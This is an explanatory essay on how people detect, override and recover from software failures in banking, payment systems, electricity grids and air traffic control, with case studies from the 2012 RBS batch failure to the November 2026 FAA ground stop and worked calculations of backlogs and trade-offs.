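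When the engineers went back to the old version, they were making a second change to a live system, and they had tested that change less well than they thought. Going back looked like the safest possible override because the old version had worked the week before. They might have done better to keep the upgrade and repeat Monday's manual repair, though nobody can know whether that would have worked for another night.

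Backlogs take a long time to clear because new work keeps arriving. Suppose a bank can process 1.2 days' work in a day and loses one full day:

time to catch up = backlog ÷ spare capacity = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days

If loading jobs by hand cuts a bank's capacity to 0.9 days' work a day, it falls further behind every night. Most systems at RBS and NatWest recovered by 26 June, but Ulster Bank's took until 10 July.

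The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, a tenth of the population. Most cash machines kept working but relied on outdated balances, so some people couldn't withdraw their own money. Companies couldn't pay their staff, and customers of other banks waited for payments from NatWest customers. The group had one useful fallback, which was to let people spend up to £200 on their debit cards whatever their recorded balance, accepting that some would overspend.

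The FCA fined the banks £42 million, after a discount for settling early. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of UK banks, fined them another £14 million, its first financial penalty, according to the Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank*. The banks also paid about £70 million in compensation to UK customers.

The FCA considered the emergency response satisfactory and blamed the preparation. The group was spending over £1 billion a year to maintain its computer systems, but its continuity policy dealt with the loss of an entire data centre, which is much less likely than a software failure. Its own auditors had identified the risk of a batch failure in 2010. Since March 2014 the group has run four separate schedulers, which RBS (2014) says makes a single failure less likely to affect several of its banks. The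 2012 failure supports this, because RBS had its own scheduler and suffered less than the other two banks.

### Deciding whether to move to the backup site

Important payment systems and exchanges have a second site, so staff can move the work there instead of repairing the first one under pressure. But somebody has to decide to move, and that decision can take most of the day.

On 27 February 2025, a storage component used by T2 failed at the same time as the mechanism that should have taken over from it. T2S, the sister system that settles securities trades, went down from 08:07 Central European Time and T2 from 10:15, according to ESMA's *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025). The operators first suspected a database fault. This held them up because moving to the backup would have reproduced any fault in the data there, according to TechSpot's *European Central Bank payment system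 crash delayed salaries*. So they checked transactions by hand, and found the defective hardware only in the afternoon.

Service returned after 18:00. Based on ESMA's start times, T2S had been down for about ten hours and T2 for about eight, although the ECB reverses the two figures. Unlike the water company's engineer with her inlet valve, T2's operators couldn't act first and diagnose later, because switching might itself do harm.

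The operators kept the payment day open. Business Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion-euro payment system* (2025) reports that deadlines moved back by several hours and banks were told to keep adding payments to the queue. The system closed by midnight. Emergency arrangements carried critical payments during the outage, but banks had trouble moving the collateral they needed because T2S was also down. Thousands of people still received wages or welfare payments late, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week*. That is a small number for a system of this size, so moving the deadlines probably prevented most of the harm. It also left banks to choose between delaying customers' wages and crediting them on trust that the money would arrive later.

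Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, complained in TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) that critical infrastructure needs a backup that starts instantly. An ECB official replied that the hardware had several backups and that the bank was investigating why they hadn't started. In 2020, T2's predecessor went down and its backup site also failed to start. Finextra's *ECB told to fix crisis management comms and disaster recovery* reports that the consultancy Deloitte then found weaknesses in how the operators tested the switch to the backup site. After the 2025 outage, the ECB drew up 20 actions, some of them about decision-making rather than equipment.

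Managers at CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, had a different reason for not switching to a backup. On the evening of 27 November 2025, Chicago time, the cooling failed at the data centre that runs CME's markets, and trading in its futures and options stopped. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, report that CME chose not to move to its backup near New York because it had information that the outage would be brief. The halt lasted about ten hours, into 28 November. It interrupted trading in oil, gold and US government bond futures from Tokyo to London, just when many investors needed to adjust their holdings for the end of the month.

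CyrusOne, the company that runs the data centre, told its clients about a problem at 4:19 that morning, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). That gave CME more than 12 hours to prepare, so slow detection doesn't explain the delay. However, an early warning about cooling doesn't necessarily mean that markets will stop.

Waiting may have been reasonable at first, since moving an exchange to its backup also causes disruption and can go wrong. The mistake is to keep waiting because the repair always seems close. Suppose moving does as much harm as two hours of outage, and the managers agree beforehand to wait two hours and then move. If the repair takes less than two hours, waiting was the best choice. If it takes longer, the total harm equals four hours of outage, twice that of moving immediately. The harm is therefore never more than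 twice that of the best choice in hindsight, and the managers don't need to predict how long the repair will take. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental rule, after the problem of when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. It assumes that the backup works, and the ECB's experience in 2020 shows that it may not.

### When many firms share a supplier

CME couldn't repair the cooling itself because it had sold the data centre to CyrusOne in 2016 and was renting space there. CyrusOne later said that staff and contractors hadn't followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

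Sharing a supplier can make each firm safer but the whole market more fragile. Suppose ten banks run their own computers, each failing independently on one day in 500. All ten then move to the same supplier, which fails on one day in 1,000. Each bank now fails half as often, but all ten fail together. The chance of that happening on any given day used to be practically zero. Now it happens about once every three years, and customers can't turn to another bank when it does.

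Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, failed this way on 20 October 2025. Thousands of websites and apps crashed or ran badly, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. The fault was in the automation that maintains AWS's entries in DNS, the directory that computers use to find one another. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes one program that writes lists of addresses and three copies of another program that apply the newest list.

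One of these copies was running unusually late. When it started, it had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, another copy had installed a much newer list. The late copy overwrote that newer list with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, with no address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to.

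AWS engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. The disruption still lasted more than 14 hours because a backlog had built up, as at Ulster Bank. The program that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

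Later that morning, automatic health checks wrongly classed working equipment as faulty and began removing it from service. Engineers switched off the automatic failover and restored the equipment to service. After the outage, AWS also disabled the two DNS programs worldwide until it could correct them.

AWS's engineers could override their own automation, though slowly, but their customers had fewer options. Some couldn't sign in to the console that controls their services, and for almost three hours they couldn't open a support request. Customers who already kept copies of their data in another region could use those, although the copies lagged behind, and the rest could do little but wait.

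In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside the operating system, made customers' Windows computers crash, then crash again when they restarted. The company soon withdrew the update, but that only protected machines that hadn't yet installed it. On many of the others, somebody had to start the computer in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. If a bank had 10,000 such computers and each took 15 minutes, 50 technicians working ten hours a day would need five days to fix them. Some firms had more work after that. The airline Delta, for example, had to work out where its crews were.

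### Six outages in a week

In November 2026, several large American organisations had failures within days of one another. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* lists failures in Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's banking services, and systems at Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency, as well as a nationwide halt to flights. The organisations gave different causes. JPMorgan Chase, for example, blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

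T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or other dependency. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thought a common agent very unlikely but wouldn't rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how companies that didn't know the cause could be sure it wasn't an attack.

MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rob Karas, an official at CISA, had his team compare that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. He said they were "up a little bit", but not significantly. This is the best evidence against a general breakdown, but it doesn't entirely contradict the experts, because the number of outages can stay normal while the outages affect far more people than usual. Karas himself called the flight halt and the Microsoft failure big events.

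Marlin's claim depends on how often prominent outages normally happen. If they occur independently, a week with six or more should come about once in 32 years at an average of one outage a week, but about every 14 months at an average of two. People also report outages more readily once a few have made the news, which makes clusters look tighter. Consistent records would help, and the EU's DORA regulation provides for some in finance. The ESAs' *2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026), from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, gives an anonymised overview of these incidents.

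The outages may also have shared a cause other than an attack. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, denied that they were a cyberattack and attributed them to many organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner said that AI now finds security holes so quickly that organisations feel they must patch them immediately, often all at once. Neither man gave evidence that this caused the November failures, but the mechanism is plausible. Google warned the same week that attackers use AI to study software updates, work out which hole each one closes, and build an attack on it. A bank that spends a month testing a patch is exposed for that month, but installing it overnight risks a failure like the one in June 2012.

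### One bank standing in for another

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said the Bank of England was examining whether banks need "enhanced recovery" for their core systems. Such recovery would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, CNA reports.

Having another bank step in would help, because a bank whose records are in disorder can't easily rescue itself. But the second bank needs records too. NatWest's balances were wrong in 2012, so a rescuer copying them would have copied the errors. It could have used Sunday's balances instead, which would have let people buy food but not spend wages paid in on Tuesday. A spending limit like the £200 one makes this manageable, but somebody has to guarantee the money. If the failed bank has 5 million customers and each may spend £200, the guarantee must cover up to £1 billion.

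The two banks would also need different suppliers, or a single supplier's failure could stop both. Someone would still have to order the handover, and the managers of a failing bank would probably hesitate even longer than CME's did, since they would be sending their customers to a competitor. A time limit agreed in advance, or a regulator with the power to order the handover, would make the arrangement much more likely to work.

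## Electricity dispatch: when operators see the grid only through software

Apart from what batteries and reservoirs supply, power stations have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. If they fall short, the generators on the grid slow down together, and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 cycles a second (60 in North America). The operators who keep supply and demand balanced may be hundreds of kilometres from a fault, and they know about it only through software and telephone calls.

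### Four layers of control

The slowest layer works a day ahead, when markets and operators choose which plants will run. A large coal or gas plant can need hours to warm up, so this choice can't wait until the evening peak. Operators can change the selection by ordering an extra plant to run. In July 2026, for example, Britain's solar panels produced so much power that few conventional plants had to run to meet demand, but the grid still needed some to keep its voltage steady. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, spent £40.8 million that month on controlling voltage, according to its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

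Dispatch is the set of instructions for how much each plant should produce in the next few minutes. A program usually proposes them, but staff can change a plant's instruction or add a limit.

When a power station fails, automatic controllers at other plants and at batteries measure the falling frequency and raise output within seconds. Operators decide beforehand how much spare capacity to keep ready, but they can't approve each response.

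A protective relay disconnects a line or generator within fractions of a second when the current or voltage passes a set limit, so that the equipment doesn't burn out. Engineers choose the relay's settings in advance. Operators in the control room learn that a line is off only after the relay has disconnected it, and they can only reconnect it afterwards.

### The price of holding back a cheap plant

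The dispatch program solves a problem of this form:

minimise the sum of c(i) · g(i), where the sum of g(i) = D, 0 ≤ g(i) ≤ G(i), and −F(l) ≤ f(l) ≤ F(l) for every line l

Here g(i) is the output of plant i in megawatts (MW), c(i) its cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) and G(i) the most it can produce. D is demand, f(l) the power flowing on line l and F(l) the most that line can carry. The problem is hard to solve by hand because power spreads over every available path, so a change at one plant alters the flow on many lines.

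Suppose a grid has two plants of 100 MW each. Plant A costs $20 per MWh and plant B costs $50. Demand is 150 MW and no line is close to its limit. The program runs A at full output and takes the rest from B:

100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = $4,500 an hour

Now an operator hears that a forest fire is burning near the line from plant A, and holds the plant to 80 MW. The program takes the missing 20 MW from B:

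80 × 20 + 70 × 50 = $5,100 an hour

Her override costs $600 an hour (20 MW at a price difference of $30 per MWh). If losing the line at full load would cause $6 million of damage, the override is worth its cost when it lowers the hourly chance of that loss by more than 1 in 10,000.

This kind of override is convenient because the operator adds one limit and the program adjusts everything else. It works only while other plants have spare capacity. At a demand of 190 MW, the same order would leave the grid 10 MW short, because A and B together could then supply only 180 MW.

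### Too many batteries to instruct by hand

An operator can dispatch two plants by telephone, but Britain's control room took over 200,000 actions to balance the grid in June 2026, according to Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. That is about one action every 13 seconds on average. Dyke attributes the growing number of actions partly to the growth in generation and storage sites.

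NESO's engineers adjust supply through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which companies quote prices for their plants and batteries to produce more (an offer) or less (a bid). If an engineer accepts an offer when a cheaper one is available, the cheaper one counts as a skip. The skip rate is the energy skipped as a share of the energy used for balancing.

Suppose an engineer needs 200 MW within two minutes. A gas plant can supply all of it at £120 per MWh, and twenty 10 MW batteries can together supply it at £100. If each instruction takes 15 seconds, instructing all the batteries takes five minutes, so the engineer reasonably picks the gas plant. If it runs for half an hour, customers pay £2,000 more than they would have for the batteries. An engineer who can override the program may therefore still have too little time to choose the cheapest supply.

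Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reports a trade body's complaint that the control room had skipped large batteries 80 percent of the time between November 2022 and May 2023. That figure isn't comparable with NESO's own, because NESO lacks the data to apply its method to any period before December 2024.

In December 2023 NESO's predecessor introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that works out instructions for batteries and other small units and sends hundreds of instructions with a single command. The operator withdrew the bulk instructions that month because of technical faults and relaunched them in January 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy*. NESO's *Skip rates* reports that by the first quarter of 2025 the control room was sending batteries more than 14 times as many instructions a day as in the last quarter of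 2023, and that the energy covered by those instructions had risen about fivefold.

The overall skip rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent that December. It averaged 31 percent in the first half of 2026, just above NESO's target of 30 percent, but rose to 35 percent in June and 39 percent in July. The skip rate for batteries was about 44 percent in July 2026, the same as a year earlier, although the battery energy in merit (cheap enough to use) had grown from 138 to 374 gigawatt-hours. The new software has let engineers use more batteries, but the number of batteries also grew.

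Modo Energy, which sells research on battery revenues, thinks matters are getting worse. It found that batteries offered more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as a year before, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount as it had then. NESO used 5 percent of the battery offers that were cheap enough, down from 12 percent. Most of that fall comes from the growth in offers, since doubling them while accepting the same amount halves the share. Modo also looks only at offers, whereas NESO's battery figure includes bids, which grew strongly in July. Even so, battery owners who get no more work after two years of new software have reason to complain.

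Some skips are good decisions. The owner of a battery behind a congested line may sell power that the line can't carry. The engineer pays the owner to stop, and half an hour later the owner tries to sell the same energy again. Paying each time can cost more over the day than using a more expensive plant once, so the engineer skips the battery. NESO's method assesses each five-minute period separately, so it records this as a skip. A skip rate of zero would be a bad target, because engineers could reach it only by giving up overrides that save money.

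Other skips come from missing information. A battery that offers 50 MW might sustain that for ten minutes or two hours, and an engineer who doesn't know which will probably prefer a gas plant. A change to Britain's grid rules required batteries to report, by 5 November 2026, how much energy they can deliver or absorb. This should help more than faster dispatch controls would. But ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that NESO may also lower the size above which units must join the Balancing Mechanism. That would give the control room even more small units to handle.

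### What machine learning does in the control room

The dispatch program relies on a figure for demand, and if that figure is wrong, it finds the cheapest way to meet the wrong level of demand. In July 2026 NESO's day-ahead forecasts missed by 813 MW on average, compared with a five-year average of 525 MW for that month. The worst miss was 4,100 MW. Solar panels are the largest source of error. Most are on homes and local networks, where the operator sees their output only as lower demand.

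NESO is rebuilding these forecasts with machine learning. In August 2026 it expected to start using the new models by the end of September, after a move to new computer systems delayed them. The move also caused faults in the old forecasting tools, so July's errors don't show how well older methods work when they run properly. NESO has also hired the consultancy Baringa to use machine learning to search its records for the causes of skips.

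Neither model sends instructions to power stations. One forecasts demand, which engineers can compare with actual demand a few hours later, and the other suggests explanations that people then test, so both are fairly easy to override. A forecast that is 4,000 MW too low soon leads to falling frequency or a shortage of reserve, but other software failures produce no such signs.

### August 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

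On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The final report of a joint US-Canadian government task force traces the blackout's start largely to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

Early that afternoon, FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working. The screens stayed on and showed no failure message, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Meanwhile, high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the utility had allowed to grow too tall, and relays disconnected one line after another. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

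Outside callers reported signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because their own system showed no problem. The utility's computer staff restarted servers that had failed but didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to watch over several utilities, had separate software for estimating the state of the grid. An analyst there had switched off its automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to switch them back on.

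Finally, a relay disconnected a line that hadn't touched anything, because a heavy overload can produce much the same readings as a short circuit. Lines and plants across the region then disconnected automatically within minutes, too quickly for anyone to intervene. The task force concluded that cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have kept the failure local, but nobody ordered this because the operators didn't know how close the grid was to collapse.

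The operators had far more time to respond than a trading firm has to stop a faulty program, but without alarms they never properly detected the fault. More training in shedding load or rerouting power would have helped little, because the operators believed the lines were still in service.

A long gap between alarms can be a sign that the alarm system has failed, if operators know how long gaps normally last. Suppose a control room receives an alarm every five minutes on average, at random times. The chance of no alarms in a given half-hour is e^−6, or about 1 in 400, so a timer could alert staff after 30 quiet minutes and prompt them to test the system. Real alarms come in clusters, which makes long gaps more common than this, so a safer design sends a test alarm every minute and uses separate equipment to warn operators when one fails to arrive.

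### April 2025: a minute and a half in Spain

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left operators very little time to react. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate, and the panel presented its findings in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

The problem was voltage, which is somewhat like water pressure. Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without delivering energy to anyone. Voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when lightly loaded lines produce it.

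Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines within Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. These steps also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The swings had also briefly lowered the voltage at times, and during those dips Spanish operators disconnected some of their shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was connected, and the voltage then began to climb.

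| Time | What happened | By hand or automatic |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Operators calm two spells of power swings | By hand |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | – |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | Automatic |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW | Automatic |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW | Automatic |
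| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding runs | Automatic |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Automatic |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects | Automatic |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, the entire load on both mainland grids.

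Operators switched the reactors by hand. From the start of the rise, they had 57 seconds until the first large disconnection and 79 seconds until the two countries began to fall out of step. In that time they had to notice the rise, judge that it would continue, choose which reactors to connect and switch them on. ENTSO-E found that the remaining reactors couldn't be ready in time, and recommends controlling reactors automatically.

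Some of the automatic equipment made the voltage problem worse. Spanish wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW absorbed only 10 when its output fell to 50 MW, whether the grid's voltage was low or dangerously high. About 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced output in the minute before the first disconnection, which raised the voltage when it needed to come down. EPRG (2026), a Cambridge energy research group, points out that transformers which adjust voltage are designed to wait before acting, to avoid needless switching.

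Operators probably had a better chance to intervene before the last minute. The voltage had been growing more variable since the morning, and they could have used those hours to bring more plants into voltage control. But they couldn't see how much they needed, because, pv magazine reports, they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators supplied. The plan made the day before didn't help either. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says its daily calculations always assumed that every plant would meet its legal duties on voltage, but several large conventional plants reached their required value less than 75 percent of the time. The rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

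Red Eléctrica blamed the plants, which is partly fair but also suits the company. The panel found fault more widely, including with the manually switched reactors and with Spanish rules that let voltage reach 435 kilovolts, even though some plants had to stay connected only up to that level. Its simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This supports connecting reactors faster but doesn't prove that automatic switching alone would have been enough.

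Small rooftop solar systems also switched off automatically as the voltage rose. Neither the national nor the local operators could monitor or control most of them, so the lost solar output appeared on their instruments as a rise in electricity use.

After the blackout, operators had to restart the grid piece by piece, using plants that can start without outside power and the lines to France and Morocco. Restart attempts failed in several Spanish regions, so operators brought in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. Telephone links to generators and local networks also failed during the recovery, which operators can't direct if they lose both their screens and their telephones. The panel wants operators and key plants to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks,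 and to test restarting every three years.

### Load shedding: a decision people take in advance

When a grid loses a large plant, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to save supply for the rest. Ignoring any help from other plants, the frequency falls at roughly this rate:

rate of fall = frequency × missing share of supply ÷ (2 × H)

H measures inertia, the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, as the number of seconds for which that energy could meet demand. If a 50-cycle grid loses a tenth of its supply and H is 5 seconds:

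50 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.5 cycles per second, every second

If other plants disconnect at 47.5 hertz to protect themselves, the whole grid could fail within five seconds. No operator can choose a district to cut off in that time, so engineers choose beforehand. They might set relays to disconnect 5 percent of demand when the frequency falls to 49 hertz and another 5 percent slightly below that, and decide which streets lose power first and that hospitals keep it. People still decide to sacrifice one district for the others, but they do so months or years before they know the circumstances.

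In April 2025, load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but didn't stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency. The Iberian failure began with high voltage, and frequency fell only once plants were already disconnecting. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. More inertia wouldn't have saved the grid either. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the two countries would have fallen out of step even with much more of it.

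Where there is rooftop solar, load shedding can worsen even an ordinary shortage. Suppose a neighbourhood uses 10 MW and its roofs produce 12 MW. It sends 2 MW to the rest of the grid, so a relay that disconnects it makes the shortage 2 MW worse. When engineers chose that neighbourhood twenty years ago, disconnecting it would have freed 10 MW. The panel suggests blocking the relay whenever power flows out of an area, and wants defence plans to respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency. It also wants grid operators and power producers to rehearse these emergencies together, which could help them find outdated settings before the relays act on them.

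## Air traffic: when manual work handles only part of the demand

Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft apart with much less software than they normally use, as long as there are fewer aircraft. So when the software fails, the people in charge hold planes on the ground. Reducing departures gives air traffic a safe fallback that payment systems lack, but it causes delays and cancelled flights for passengers.

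Reaching this safe state takes time, because planes already in the air must keep flying until they can land. Suppose 4,000 planes are flying when departures stop, every flight lasts two hours, and the take-offs were evenly spread. Half an hour later, 3,000 planes are still in the air, and the last one lands two hours after departures stopped. Controllers have to guide them all down with whatever equipment still works.

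### From the flight plan to the controller's screen

Before a flight through controlled airspace, the airline files a flight plan that gives the aircraft's type, speed and route. The route includes waypoints, or named points on the map. In most of Europe the plan goes first to Eurocontrol, the organisation that manages the continent's air traffic network. Its computers convert the plan to a standard format, add more waypoints and send it to the countries that need it, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

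In the UK, a message switch passes the flight plan to FPRSA-R, a program at the Swanwick control centre in Hampshire that works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace. FPRSA-R sends the result to an older system, NAS, which supplies the flight data on controllers' screens. If an aircraft calls and its data is missing, the controller may have to enter it while directing the other aircraft in the area.

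Controllers keep planes apart in the air, while flow managers decide how many flights may enter an area and when. Suppose a control centre can handle 60 flights in the next hour and airlines want to send 100. The flow managers agree a limit with Eurocontrol, which gives each flight a take-off time, and 40 flights wait on the ground. These limits apply only to flights leaving from Europe and neighbouring regions, so a plane from Los Angeles can still take off, and controllers have to deal with it when it arrives.

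### The flight plan that stopped the UK system

28 August 2023 was a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year. At 08:32, FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

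The program treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself from the controllers' system, as its designers had intended. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply and room, which protected it against equipment failure, but it ran the same software. NATS, which controls air traffic over the UK, had specified how the program should handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that part when writing the code. The program had processed over 15 million plans before one exposed the mistake.

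NATS defends the shutdown on the grounds that the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and that dropping a plan might have corrupted later messages that amended it. The review panel still thinks the software should have been able to set the faulty plan aside and continue. The panel seems to have the better argument, because one missing plan gives a controller some extra work, whereas the shutdown removed more than nine-tenths of the country's processing capacity. The software could set aside one unreadable plan, along with any later messages about that flight, and shut down only if several plans in a row fail.

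### Why four hours of stored data lasted only two

Staff started typing in flight data by hand straight away, but with seven terminals they could manage about 60 plans an hour. The software handles 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak.

NAS always holds the flight data for the next four hours, so controllers had reliable data at first. But the data goes out of date as airlines and pilots change routes, altitudes and departure times. At 800 flights an hour, NAS holds data for about 3,200 flights. If 5 percent of them change each hour, staff have 160 changes to enter. Even if a change takes half as long to enter as a new plan, they can enter only 120 an hour, so the data gets steadily worse.

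NATS told the panel that it would have to restrict traffic after about two hours no matter how much data it stored. Holding eight hours of data would mainly give controllers more outdated data.

Once the usable store has run out, unprocessed work grows at the rate by which demand exceeds what people can do by hand:

growth of the backlog = demand − manual capacity

800 − 60 = 740 flights an hour

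Without any limit on traffic, almost 1,500 flights would have lacked data after two more hours. Doubling the number of terminals and trained staff would have slowed the growth only to 680 flights an hour. Flow managers could stop it by cutting demand to what staff could enter, and they did so in steps:

| Time | Repair work | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | No special limit |
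| 09:06 | On-site engineers contact a specialist at home | No special limit |
| 11:00 | Attempts to restart continue | 360 |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives | 360 |
| 12:30 | Engineers examine detailed system logs | 60 |
| 12:39 | The manufacturer joins a call | 60 |
| 13:00 | Engineers have isolated the faulty plan | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions | No special limit |

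The limit of 60 matched the manual capacity. According to NATS, staff then had to spend more of their time on planes already approaching from neighbouring countries, which a departure limit could not hold back, so they had less capacity for new flights. Flow managers also exempted 365 flights that they judged controllers could handle safely.

NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure, and about three-quarters of planned flights operated. But over 700,000 passengers faced delays or cancellations. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours.

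The backlog here consisted of passengers who needed seats, rather than computer jobs as at Ulster Bank. If airlines have 60,000 spare seats a day on the right routes, rebooking 300,000 people takes five days. The actual rebooking lasted until the following weekend, partly because planes and crews were in the wrong places.

Lifting the limits didn't bring the flights back that evening, because airlines had already cancelled so many. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so. Airlines complained that they could have prepared if they had been warned earlier. Eurocontrol sent its first notice more than two hours after the failure, which some smaller airports learned about from the BBC. NATS feared that early warnings about faults it might soon fix would cause needless disruption. That disruption would matter, but airlines can respond to an uncertain warning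 with cheap preparations, such as keeping a spare crew at the airport.

### Nearly six hours to repair a known alarm

Detection took seconds, because alarms reached the engineers immediately. Diagnosis took almost four and a half hours.

The engineers on site each look after 50 to 60 systems, so they know how to restart equipment but don't know each system in detail. Specialists, who each know roughly five systems, work on site on ordinary weekdays, but on this holiday the specialist was on call at home. He tried to help remotely for about an hour, then had to drive in through heavy traffic to restart the hardware.

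The restarts failed because the message switch sent the same faulty plan again each time FPRSA-R reconnected. The plan was in a queue that resent its messages automatically. Engineers had set up a separate queue to hold back new messages and assumed that nothing was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault.

The manufacturer had built both systems and knew how they worked together. Nineteen minutes after joining the call, it told staff how to isolate the plan. Testing and restarting took another hour and a half.

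If NATS had brought in the manufacturer when it first phoned its own specialist, and the remaining steps had taken as long as they did, automatic processing would have resumed at 10:54, six minutes before the first traffic limit. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out other causes. But a rule to phone the manufacturer after, say, 30 minutes would have little downside.

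The alternatives are much more expensive. NATS estimated that keeping a specialist on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost at least £11.5 million a year. About 200 extra staff entering flight data could replace 80 percent of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months, for £10.75 million a year. The failure cost roughly £75 million to £100 million, so even if the extra staff prevented all of that loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS said they would also make more mistakes than the software. The panel agreed that full manual cover wasn't justified, but recommended matching specialists' hours to air traffic levels, for instance by having them on site throughout the summer.

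### The US ground stop of November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, a technical problem led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to hold departures at every US airport. It was one of several large American outages that month.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been replacing an old copper line with optical fibre and installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded its older parts. AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. According to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop*, a controller in Chicago said the centre had "lost all frequencies and automation for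 handoffs and strips". Handoffs pass a plane from one controller to the next, and strips are the records that track each flight.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at that moment. Some radios and radars still worked, so controllers could keep guiding them. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio report in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the planes had landed safely using "well-known procedures". Still, 827 flights diverted that day, and 670 of those returned to their departure airports, according to figures from the analytics company Cirium in Afar's *FAA Issues Rare Nationwide Ground Stop*. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after technicians had isolated the Arkansas site and a radar site in Texas with similar new equipment. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

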